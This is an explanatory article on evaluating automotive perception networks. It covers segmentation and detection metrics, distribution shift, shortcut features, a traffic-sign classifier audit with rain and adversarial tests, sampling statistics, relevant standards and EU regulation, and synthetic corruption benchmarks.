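# Testing automotive perception networks beyond accuracy and IoU: distribution shift, feature use and IT security

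## What accuracy and IoU measure, and what they leave out

A perception network is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. It takes a camera image, a LiDAR point cloud (distances measured with laser pulses) or a radar recording as input. It outputs something a driving function can act on, such as the class of a traffic sign, a box around a cyclist or the set of pixels that show road. Almost all such networks are deep neural networks (DNNs), functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand.

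Developers usually judge a perception network by its average score on test images that resemble the training images. This average does not show whether the network still works when conditions change, relies on sensible features of the scene, or withstands an attacker. These limitations come partly from what the scores measure and partly from the choice of test images.

### Tasks and labelled data

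An image classifier outputs one class for a whole input, such as "stop sign" for a cropped photograph. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class such as road, sky or pedestrian to every pixel, without separating one pedestrian from the next.

During training, the network makes a prediction for a labelled image, a loss function expresses the gap between prediction and label as a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats many times over the whole dataset. The labels, or "ground truth", often come from people and are expensive. For the widely used Cityscapes dataset, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded street scenes in 50 cities, most of them German, and had annotators outline everything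 visible in 5,000 images. Each image took more than an hour and a half. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even the ground truth is somewhat uncertain.

The team split the images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (comparing settings during development) and 1,525 for the final test. It withholds the test labels. All images from a city are in the same part, so a network cannot score well merely because it trained on the same streets.

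### Scores for pixels

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. For segmentation that means the share of pixels, which is a poor guide, because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it misses.

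Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and the network labels 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. That gives 60 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. In a two-megapixel image where every other pixel is correct, the same prediction has a pixel accuracy of 99.997%. IoU is clearly more informative here, but it doesn't show where the errors are. The 40 missed pixels could be a thin rim around the body or both legs.

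Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU over all classes, so large classes don't outweigh small ones. Within each class, however, the usual procedure adds up the pixels of the entire test set before dividing. Suppose the test set contains 100,000 pedestrian pixels and the network labels all of them correctly except for the 200 pixels of one pedestrian, whom it misses completely. The class IoU falls from 100% to 99.8%, and the mIoU over the 19 classes that Cityscapes evaluates falls by about 0.01 percentage points. If the network also mislabels other pixels as pedestrian, the denominator grows and the miss lowers the IoU even less.

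To correct for IoU's bias toward large objects, Cordts and colleagues added a second score that weights each pixel by the average size of objects in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. In *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) computed IoU separately for each image and class before averaging. One of their networks, DeepLabV3+, has an mIoU on Cityscapes of 80.9 when pixels are pooled across all images, 70.2 when scores are averaged image by image, and 17.1 on the worst 5% of images for each class.

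The choice of average can also change how two networks compare. In the same study, DeepLabV3 has a pooled IoU of 81.5 on trucks and UNet has 65.6, but their image-by-image scores are 53.9 and 53.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the pooled gap to UNet's trouble with large trucks close to the camera. Neither average weights errors by how dangerous they are, and the image-by-image score is not obviously the better one for driving, since a truck that fills the view is also the one the car may be about to hit.

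### Scores for boxes

An object detector's box commonly counts as a hit if its class is right and it overlaps a ground-truth box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold below which the system discards boxes. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more objects but usually also produces more false alarms.

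Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class. Suppose a test set holds two pedestrians and the detector outputs three boxes: a hit at confidence 0.9, a false alarm at 0.8 and a hit at 0.6. A threshold just under 0.9 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Just under 0.8, precision drops to 0.5 and recall stays at 0.5. Just under 0.6, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. The evaluator then assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or beyond, so the resulting curve never rises as recall grows. *DART* (2024) sets out a version of AP, following the COCO image benchmark, that averages the curve's precision at 101 evenly spaced recall values, which gives about 0.83 in this example.

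Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. In mAP50, a detection counts as a hit at an IoU of 0.5 or more. The stricter COCO score also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, 2018), so it rewards tighter boxes.

A vehicle runs its detector at one threshold, whereas AP averages over all of them, so detectors with similar AP can perform differently in use. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report nearly the same AP50 for two detectors on cars in clear daylight, 0.78 for YOLOv8n and 0.76 for Faster R-CNN. At the thresholds used for the reported precision and recall, YOLOv8n has a precision of 0.82 and finds 70% of the cars. Faster R-CNN finds 81%, but more than half of its boxes are false alarms. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists among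 AP's deficiencies that it does not suggest a threshold at which to operate the detector. AP serves mainly to compare algorithms, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that it gives limited information about how well one configuration performs in absolute terms.

Averaging over classes also hides differences between them. The best detector in the same study, YOLO11m, has an mAP50 of 0.68, which is the mean of 0.83 for cars and values between 0.62 and 0.64 for buses, trucks and people. Its recall for people is 0.55.

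### The assumption that test and road are alike

Better averaging would fix some of these problems, but it would not remove the assumption, shared by all these scores, that the test images and the images the vehicle will meet come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good i.i.d. test result supports an expectation about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

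For a vehicle, the relevant conditions are those of its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road types, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which a driving function is designed to work. Any difference between a network's training data and the data it processes in use is a distribution shift. Cityscapes deliberately excludes heavy rain and snow, so an mIoU of 81 on its test set is not evidence of how well a network works in a snowstorm. When YOLO11m was trained only on clear daytime scenes, its mAP50 fell from 0.68 to 0.32 on night images, although these came from a different dataset and may have differed in more than darkness.

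Networks with equal scores do not all lose the same amount under a distribution shift, so a developer cannot measure the loss once and subtract it from every network's score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The data do not determine a single network, just as a system with more unknowns than equations does not determine a single solution.

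In their experiment on image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. When brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed affects accuracy much more under some disturbances than others.

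In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the segmentation networks DeepLabV3+ and UPerNet have almost the same pooled mIoU on Cityscapes, 80.9 and 81.0, but they score 25.9 and 41.6 on a set of night-time driving images. Because their architectures differ, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, but a developer choosing between them by Cityscapes score would not see the difference at night.

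Researchers disagree about how common this problem is. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data often rise together across many models, and calls the evidence for underspecification in computer vision "nuanced". *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, found that the results of repeated training runs varied about as much on shifted data (a standard deviation of 2.6 points) as on familiar data (2.0), once two datasets with small test subgroups were excluded. This may be because its datasets supply several training domains and a shifted validation set. A higher standard score is therefore usually a good sign, but a safety argument concerns one particular network, and a developer cannot tell from the score how far that network's performance will fall on shifted data.

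Underspecification also affects which features a network uses. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models for answering questions about images that gave identical answers on most of the data but relied on different visual clues. Some clues are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark built on the simulator CARLA, reports that the driving model HiP-AD is more likely to mistake an animal for a pedestrian when its legs are clearly visible and look human, and that the model places the bounding box around the legs.

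### Two inventories of what can go wrong

Engineers in the car industry have tried to list such weaknesses systematically. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (HAD stands for highly automated driving), name five "DNN insufficiencies":

- Lack of generalization: accuracy falls when the input distribution changes, for instance when a network trained on European-looking cities runs in Asia.
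- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input, such as dust or insects on the lens or a deliberate attack, degrade the output.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can state rigorously which input features led to a decision.
- Lack of plausibility: the network outputs physically impossible things, such as pedestrians of impossible size, or gives high confidence to wrong predictions.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs more time, memory or computation than the vehicle can spare.

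An insufficiency stays latent until particular data, called a "triggering event", cause a measurable error such as a missed detection. Only some errors lead to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as needless braking.

Sämann and colleagues also sort metrics into four groups, covering prediction quality, safety, efficiency and dataset quality. Prediction quality metrics, including IoU, compare outputs with ground truth. Safety metrics draw on the network's internals, for example on heat maps of the image regions that influenced a decision, or on uncertainty estimates. The group names can mislead, because IoU on images with a dirty lens counts as a prediction quality metric, however much it matters for safety. Sämann and colleagues recommend using prediction quality metrics on altered test data to measure robustness and generalization. In 2020 they wrote that hardly anyone had researched safety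 metrics.

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two other Bosch engineers describe fourteen "safety concerns", which are sources of weakness in the network rather than missing properties, and group them by where they arise.

| Where the concern arises | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | The ODD defies detailed specification; data cover it incompletely; the world changes over time |
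| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and the target domain |
| The DNN itself | Side effects of design choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; evaluation that ignores safety relevance; unknown predictions in rare cases |

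They connect these concerns to harm through a chain taken from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when no component is broken. A concern leaves the network with a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition activates it, and the network produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously. In one of their examples, the concern is brittleness, the trigger is a patch an attacker placed in the scene, the wrong output is a missed stop sign, and the hazard is a car that does not stop. In another, the scene contains a type of sign that requires stopping but was absent from the training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

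### Three questions for testing

Counting wrong outputs is not enough because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, very different triggers can produce the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A network might miss a stop sign because snow covers half of it, because the network has learned to expect a certain kind of pole, or because someone put a sticker on the sign. In an average score, each case counts as one missed sign, and only if the test set contains such a sign.

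The first of these cases is about whether performance holds when the data change. This includes lack of generalization, robustness to natural variation, and concerns about coverage, change over time, domain mismatch and rare cases. The pole case is about whether the network uses meaningful features. This is the practical issue behind missing explainability, biased data and the gap between what developers intend and what training produces. Implausible outputs can be a symptom of a network relying on the wrong features.

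The sticker makes the input an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network err, often in a way that people do not notice or find suspicious. Both inventories group attacks with dirt and noise, the first under robustness and the second under brittleness. Testing them separately is better because they cause failures differently. Dirt does not land where it does most damage, so a large sample of dirty images gives a fair estimate of how often the network fails. An attacker searches for an alteration that works, and a network can pass thousands of random disturbances and still fail on that one. Abrecht and colleagues also note that training against adversarial examples may reduce robustness to some natural corruptions.

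A few entries fit none of the three questions. Testers need to measure efficiency on the vehicle's own hardware, where a late detection can do as much harm as a wrong one. They also need to check label quality and leakage between datasets before running any test, because errors there distort every later score.

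## Turning the three questions into requirements with a pass mark

To determine whether a network "works in heavy rain", testers must first define heavy rain, then choose the test images, the metric and the score needed to pass. A requirement with a pass mark fixes these choices before the test begins. Requirements for feature use and attacks involve the same kinds of choices, but they are harder to make and defend.

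*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) applies the whole process to a small traffic sign classifier. The team came from the car parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜViT and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and called the project AIMobilityAuditPrep.

### The audit and its verdicts

The team selected the parts of existing automotive standards that matter for AI and added what was missing. This produced 50 generic requirements on performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole driving system, others only to its AI component. The team left fairness and privacy for later.

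Each requirement has a grade for every Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the risk scale of ISO 26262, which is the standard on hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers determine the level, from A (lowest risk) to D, based on the severity of possible injuries, the exposure to the hazard and how well people can control it. A classifier that only displays the speed limit to a driver carries little risk. If it also feeds a system that sets the car's speed, the team expects ASIL A, so it drew on requirements that are "highly recommended" at that level. The three requirements it reports are highly recommended at all four levels. The ASIL helps to decide which requirements apply, but it does not set a pass mark.

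The classifier is a ResNet-18, a common network architecture. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of signs, without adding altered copies of the images. Its input is an image already cropped to one sign. In a car, a separate detector would supply this crop. The team chose traffic sign recognition from ten driving functions mainly because it was easy to build and test, although lane keeping and road user detection matter more for safety.

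For every requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, then describes the procedure, and finally gives a pass or fail verdict. The procedure may involve computing a metric or inspecting evidence such as code and documents.

| Requirement | Parameters | Procedure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in heavy rain | Classify 2,580 images with simulated rain | About 79% | Fail |
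| 7, with an attack as the worst case | Accuracy above 90% at a perturbation budget of 0.3 | Alter the images with PGD, an algorithm that computes harmful pixel changes | About 21% | Fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | None | Inspect documentation, code and datasets | Three disjoint datasets | Pass |
| 33: explanations allow a comparison of the trained model with its intended design | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour and/or shape | View heat maps for 60 random images per class | Most important regions in the centre | Pass |

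The perturbation budget is the largest change the attack may make to an input. The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most to the predicted class.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the procedure. The results are useful for that, partly because each verdict raises a question that any real audit would also have to answer.

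### Where a pass mark comes from

The team chose the 90% pass mark itself, reasoning that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistant with 90% accuracy would still be reliable enough. It says the number is only an example, and that in a real case domain experts would have to justify it for the ODD and the level of automation.

Such a justification would start from the harm and work back to the accuracy the network needs. Suppose a carmaker decides that in heavy rain its vehicle may fail to read at most one speed limit sign in 1,000. The vehicle classifies each sign in five camera frames and accepts a class if at least three frames agree on it. If errors in the five frames were independent, an accuracy of 90% per frame would leave about 0.9% of signs without a correct reading, nearly nine times the limit. Meeting the limit would require slightly more than 95% per frame. If the frames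 always failed together, because the same dirt or glare affected all five, voting would not help and the network would need 99.9%.

The numbers in this example are invented, but an auditor can dispute each step of the calculation, unlike a bare "90% is sufficient". The calculation also shows how much the pass mark depends on the rest of the vehicle. Requirement 7 applies to the entire system, whereas the audit measured only the classifier on ready-made crops. In real rain, the detector may miss the sign, so the classifier never receives it, but a digital map with stored speed limits could make up for some of the classifier's errors.

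A pass mark for sign recognition needs a minimum for each safety-relevant class as well as an overall figure. If all 43 classes are equally common, a network that misreads every stop sign but recognises every image of the other 42 classes has an accuracy of 97.7%.

### Sampling error

The 79% is an estimate from a sample, and another 2,580 images would give a slightly different number. For n independent images and a measured accuracy p, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

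p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.79 and n = 2,580, this gives a margin of ±1.6 percentage points, or a range of 77.4% to 80.6%. The 11-point gap to the pass mark is too large to be explained by the random choice of images, so sampling error is not a reason to doubt the "fail".

The sample is much too small to measure accuracy for single classes. The 2,580 images divide evenly into 60 for each of the 43 classes, so the team probably used 60 per class. At that size, a measured accuracy of 79% has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 10 points.

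Sampling error matters most close to the pass mark. If the rule is "more than 90% on the test set", a network whose true accuracy is exactly 90% passes about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true accuracy exceeds 90%, an auditor has to require a higher measured score, about 91% on 2,580 images or 96% on 100 images. This stricter rule also rejects some acceptable networks. A network with a true accuracy of 90.5% would pass it on 2,580 images only about one time in five. Using a larger test set is the fair way to reduce such rejections.

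Any pass mark is weaker if a developer can attempt the test repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 89% and with unrelated errors on the test images. The chance that at least one scores above 90% on 2,580 images is about two in three. In practice the versions would share many errors, which lowers this chance, but the developer would also tune later versions to the known test images, which raises it. An audit should therefore record how often anyone has used the test set, and keep some data that the developer never sees.

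A tester can bound the rate of a rare failure from the number of trials without any failure. If a network fails each trial with probability f, the probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. At f = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failure in 300 independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large n, the 95% bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the number of trials needed for the same 1% bound to about 473. To show a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure.

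These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling images. The audit used one trained network and one rain simulation. Training with a different random seed or simulating a different rain density might change the result by more than 1.6 points, and testing more images with the same network and simulation would not reveal this.

### Independent test data

All of these formulas assume that images are independent, but in driving data they rarely are. A camera records many frames per second, so neighbouring frames show the same sign from almost the same angle and in the same light.

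This causes two errors. One is data leakage, where information from the test set reaches the network during development. If frames from one drive past a sign end up in both the training and the test set, the network can recognise that particular sign and its background, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against this and advise taking the images for different datasets from different recordings.

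The other error remains even if every test scene is new. Frames of one scene tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of separate scenes. For groups of m frames whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of images is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

GTSRB comes from video, and its training images form tracks of 30 frames of the same physical sign. If the 2,580 rain images had been 86 complete tracks with a correlation of 0.5 within each track, they would count as about 166 independent images, and the interval around 79% would grow from 1.6 to 6.2 points on either side. With perfect correlation, they would count as only 86 images, and the interval would grow to 8.6 points. The team did not describe its sample in terms of tracks or correlation, so the true interval could be 1.6 points or wider on either side. By the same reasoning, detecting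 300 pedestrians without a miss is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1% if they come from only ten recordings.

Requirement 30 passed because documents and code showed that the team had split the data into three disjoint datasets before training. But consecutive frames can still end up in different datasets, so disjoint files are not enough. Alagarswamy and colleagues report the datasets as independent without saying whether they kept each physical sign within one dataset. For a stronger check, the auditor can inspect the documents and also measure overlap by comparing recording times and positions across datasets and searching for near-identical images. The auditor can also compute the confidence interval by resampling whole recordings instead of single frames, to account for frames that fail together.

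Training and test data should be split by the largest unit that will be new when the vehicle is in use. For images of single signs, that unit is the track. For street scenes it is the place, as in Cityscapes, which is split by city. Leakage can also occur without shared files, for instance when a developer picks the confidence threshold that works best on the test set, or starts from a network already trained on the test images.

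The team also considers it a strength that the datasets follow the same underlying distribution. This is right for a fair in-distribution score, but it means that passing Requirement 30 provides no evidence of how the network copes with distribution shift.

### Can the rain, the attack and the heat maps answer the question?

The image-processing library albumentations simulated the rain by drawing streaks over clear pictures. Real rain also leaves drops on the windscreen, throws up spray behind other vehicles and makes surfaces reflect. Alagarswamy and colleagues leave it to domain experts to judge whether the strength and structure of the simulated drops are representative. Without that judgement, the 79% shows only that the network is sensitive to this filter, and its accuracy in heavy rain in Germany might be higher or lower. They also do not report the accuracy on the same images without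 rain. Similar networks usually get well over 95% of clean GTSRB images right, so the filter probably caused most of the errors, but an audit report should include the comparison.

The attack is less realistic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows every colour value of every pixel to shift by up to 76 of the 255 brightness levels. Researchers commonly test colour photographs with a budget of 8 levels. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale or the number of steps in the search, both of which another laboratory would need to repeat the test. An attacker would have to change the image data between the camera and the network. The team notes that physical attacks, such as altering the sign, pose the larger threat and are more important to test.

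It is also unclear what 90% should mean here, since an attacker can choose a sign from the other 10%. A failed attack test proves that harmful inputs exist within the budget, but a pass shows only that one search did not find any.

The heat map test has a more basic problem, because it is hard to see how this classifier could have failed it. GTSRB crops leave a margin of only about a tenth around the sign, so the centre of the image is always on the sign. A network that recognised a class by a scratch or a bolt on the few physical signs in its training data would also produce a centred heat map. The test is even easier to pass because the criterion says "figure, colour and/or shape". A network that looked only at the red ring would comply, even though the signs for 20 and 50 km/h have the same ring and shape and differ only in one digit.

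By the rule of three, viewing 60 maps per class without finding a bad one limits the share of bad maps to about 5% in each class. This holds only if the viewers would recognise a bad map. One way to check is to train a second network on images in which a coloured square in the corner indicates the class. If the same viewers pass this network too, the procedure cannot detect a shortcut. As a possible improvement, the team mentions an automatic test of how much the network uses the background. This would also allow a numerical pass mark, such as a minimum share of the heat inside the sign's outline.

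### What the standards ask for

Standards do not contain ready-made pass marks. BSI (2023) described the important automotive regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features. The situation has since improved, mostly through guidance on which properties to test.

| Standard | Subject | What it asks of tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | Look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria the manufacturer has set |
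| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Derive safety requirements for the AI component and test properties such as robustness and generalization |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series (from 2021) | Robustness of neural networks | Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods; part 2 covers formal methods, which prove a property for a whole range of inputs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Rate threats by impact and feasibility, and verify the countermeasures |

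Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared these and other documents in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, using the five DNN insufficiencies of Sämann and colleagues. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that the standards together do not fully cover the five insufficiencies. ISO/SAE 21434, for example, touches only on robustness.

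Pavlitska and colleagues also propose a way to decide which tests matter most. They run a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 on the same perception network. Automotive engineers already do both, but usually separately. In the paper's example, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the resulting risk as high. They give the same risk level to poisoned training images, which they consider easy to inject. These ratings are expert judgement on a generic system, and another team might reach different ones, but they give a reason for testing one attack before another. The audit had no such reason for choosing PGD.

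### What the law asks for

To sell a vehicle model in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval from an authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. Standards are mostly voluntary, but they influence what an authority accepts as the state of the art. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), authorities and testing organisations refer to standards including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 when they evaluate safety concepts.

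UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets binding rules for cybersecurity. The manufacturer must exhaustively assess the risks to a vehicle type, treat them, and test whether the security measures work. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing" beforehand. The authority or its technical service also tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on high risks.

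The regulation does not define "sufficient". Authorities must share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with each other, so common pass marks could develop. Manufacturers must consider relevant threats beyond those the regulation lists, which gives an authority grounds to ask about attacks on a perception network. The regulation may not cover an attack that uses only a printed sticker, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components.

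The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems apply to type-approved vehicles only indirectly. These requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against manipulated training data and adversarial examples. As the German car industry association explains in VDA's *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026), vehicles fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, for which only a few articles apply, among them the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Separate acts for the sector are to bring the substantive requirements into type-approval law, and whoever drafts those acts must take the AI Act's requirements into account. In February 2026, Taylor Wessing reported that no such acts existed yet.

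It is not even settled which AI systems count as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk under this route if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The VDA complains that the European Commission's draft guidelines do not explain whether type approval counts as such an assessment. The association has an interest in a narrow reading, but the gap it describes affects everyone planning a test programme.

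There is some time to close it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. The rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards meant to specify the Act's requirements in technical detail, and it concerns quality management.

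### What followed the audit

In *Automated driving as an AI application area*, BSI describes the 2022 project as a first step towards a technical guideline. The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations for practice, according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security.

In January 2025, the agency submitted BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles, whose parent body adopts regulations such as No. 155. The working party listed it for discussion under "Artificial Intelligence in vehicles". As its title indicates, the document covers the process of deriving and evaluating requirements. This focus fits the audit, where the procedure was easy to write down but the parameters were hard to justify.

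BSI's latest framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), is broader. BSI published a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August. The security consultancy usd, in *A5* (2026), describes the first criteria as a baseline for any technology and application, with an audit method that follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements. An auditor can use such a baseline to decide how to collect and document evidence about a perception network, but not to determine how accurate a sign classifier must be in rain.

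### Test results in a safety case

A manufacturer justifies such numbers in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. The safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. A test result is one piece of this evidence, and it needs a written argument that connects it to the claim.

Take the claim that a vehicle reads speed limits reliably enough in heavy rain. A score above the pass mark supports it only together with several other statements:

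- The pass mark follows from the hazard analysis and from what the rest of the vehicle does.
- The simulated rain predicts performance in real rain, which the developer can check on a smaller set of real recordings.
- The test scenes are independent of the training data, and the confidence interval takes related frames into account.
- The detector finds the signs in the first place.

If one of these is missing, the score is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim. Writing them down also shows a reviewer where to look for counter-evidence.

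The audit's score of 79% would contradict the claim. The developer could then train the classifier on rainy images, which may raise the score. The developer could also exclude heavy rain from the ODD, but this replaces the original claim with the claim that the vehicle reliably notices heavy rain and stops using the classifier, which needs its own test and pass mark. If the vehicle instead relies on map data when the camera is uncertain, someone has to show how often the map is out of date. Lowering the pass mark to 75% after seeing the result would be legitimate only if the hazard analysis had contained an error.

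For severe hazards, measured failure rates are not enough, because nobody can collect three million independent examples of pedestrians in every relevant condition. Safety cases therefore combine these rates with other evidence. Tests of robustness and feature use are meant to reveal particular weaknesses that would make it wrong to extend the measured rate to untested situations. Other evidence comes from measures taken during development, such as checking the coverage of the training data, and from monitors that catch errors while the vehicle is driving. There is no accepted formula for how much a clean result in one of these areas should raise confidence in the overall failure rate, so this remains a matter of judgement.

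Attack results are used differently in the argument because attacks have no natural frequency to multiply by. The security part of the case is based on what an attacker would need, what a successful attack could cause and which countermeasures remain. The 21% from the audit would be somewhat relevant if an attacker could reach the image data inside the vehicle. If the manufacturer can show that an attacker cannot reach it, tests with altered signs become more relevant.

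All this evidence applies only to one version of the network. UNECE (2024) recommends renewed certification if a software update to an AI function would significantly change certified functions, and Taylor Wessing advises repeating earlier tests after every change. A retrained network therefore needs the full set of tests, because new weights can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. Each repetition also reuses the test data, so a manufacturer that updates its networks regularly has to keep recording new test scenes.

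## Testing with synthetic noise, blur, weather and sensor faults

The simulated rain in the traffic sign audit is a corruption, meaning a synthetic degradation of a sensor recording at a set severity. The audit used one corruption at one strength. A fuller test applies many corruptions at several strengths to the same labelled recordings to find where the network stops working. This takes little extra work because the labels already exist. The tester can also compare each degraded recording with its clean original, and so knows that the degradation caused the drop in the score. The test does not establish whether the result carries over to real weather.

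### From the ODD to a curve

Testers start by listing everything that can degrade the sensor data: the weather and light conditions in the ODD, and the possible faults in the vehicle's sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes into five groups: hardware (a cracked lens), environment (fog or mud), calibration (a camera knocked out of position), sensor software (frozen or late frames) and combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. Environmental causes mostly fall under ISO 21448, while hardware, calibration and software faults mostly fall under ISO 26262. Testing only weather therefore leaves a gap under ISO 26262.

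The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose a corruption for each item on the list and set several severities, in physical units where possible, up to the edge of the ODD and one step beyond.
2. Apply the corruptions to labelled test data and record the random seeds, so that others can recreate every image.
3. Run the unchanged network and compute the same scores as on clean data, including the scores for single classes.
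4. Plot each score against severity, and mark the required score and the edge of the ODD.

The severities below come from two sources. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines for cameras, LiDAR and radar. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for vehicles with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR.

| Condition or fault | Severity steps | Source |
|---|---|---|
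| Fog | Visibility of 300, 150 and 50 m | Liu and colleagues |
| Snowfall | 5, 35 and 70 mm per hour | Liu and colleagues |
| Failed cameras | 2, 4 and 5 of 6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Lost LiDAR beams | 8, 16 and 20 of 32 | Liu and colleagues |
| Camera and LiDAR out of alignment | 1°, 2° and 3°, in a growing share of the data | Liu and colleagues |
| Late frames | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 s at 10 frames per second | Possenti and colleagues |

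The plot matters because performance does not always fall evenly. When Liu and colleagues tested six 3D object detectors, most corruptions lowered the scores roughly linearly. In fog, the scores held up at the first two severities and dropped sharply at the third, so a tester who stopped at 150 m visibility would have missed the drop.

Degraded copies of a scene, like neighbouring video frames, add little independent evidence. Making 75 versions of each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images produces 37,500 images but still only 500 scenes.

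### The common-corruption suite

Many published tests go back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the test photographs of an image classification dataset and applied 15 corruptions at five severities each:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete portions; impulse noise, as from bit errors.
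- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

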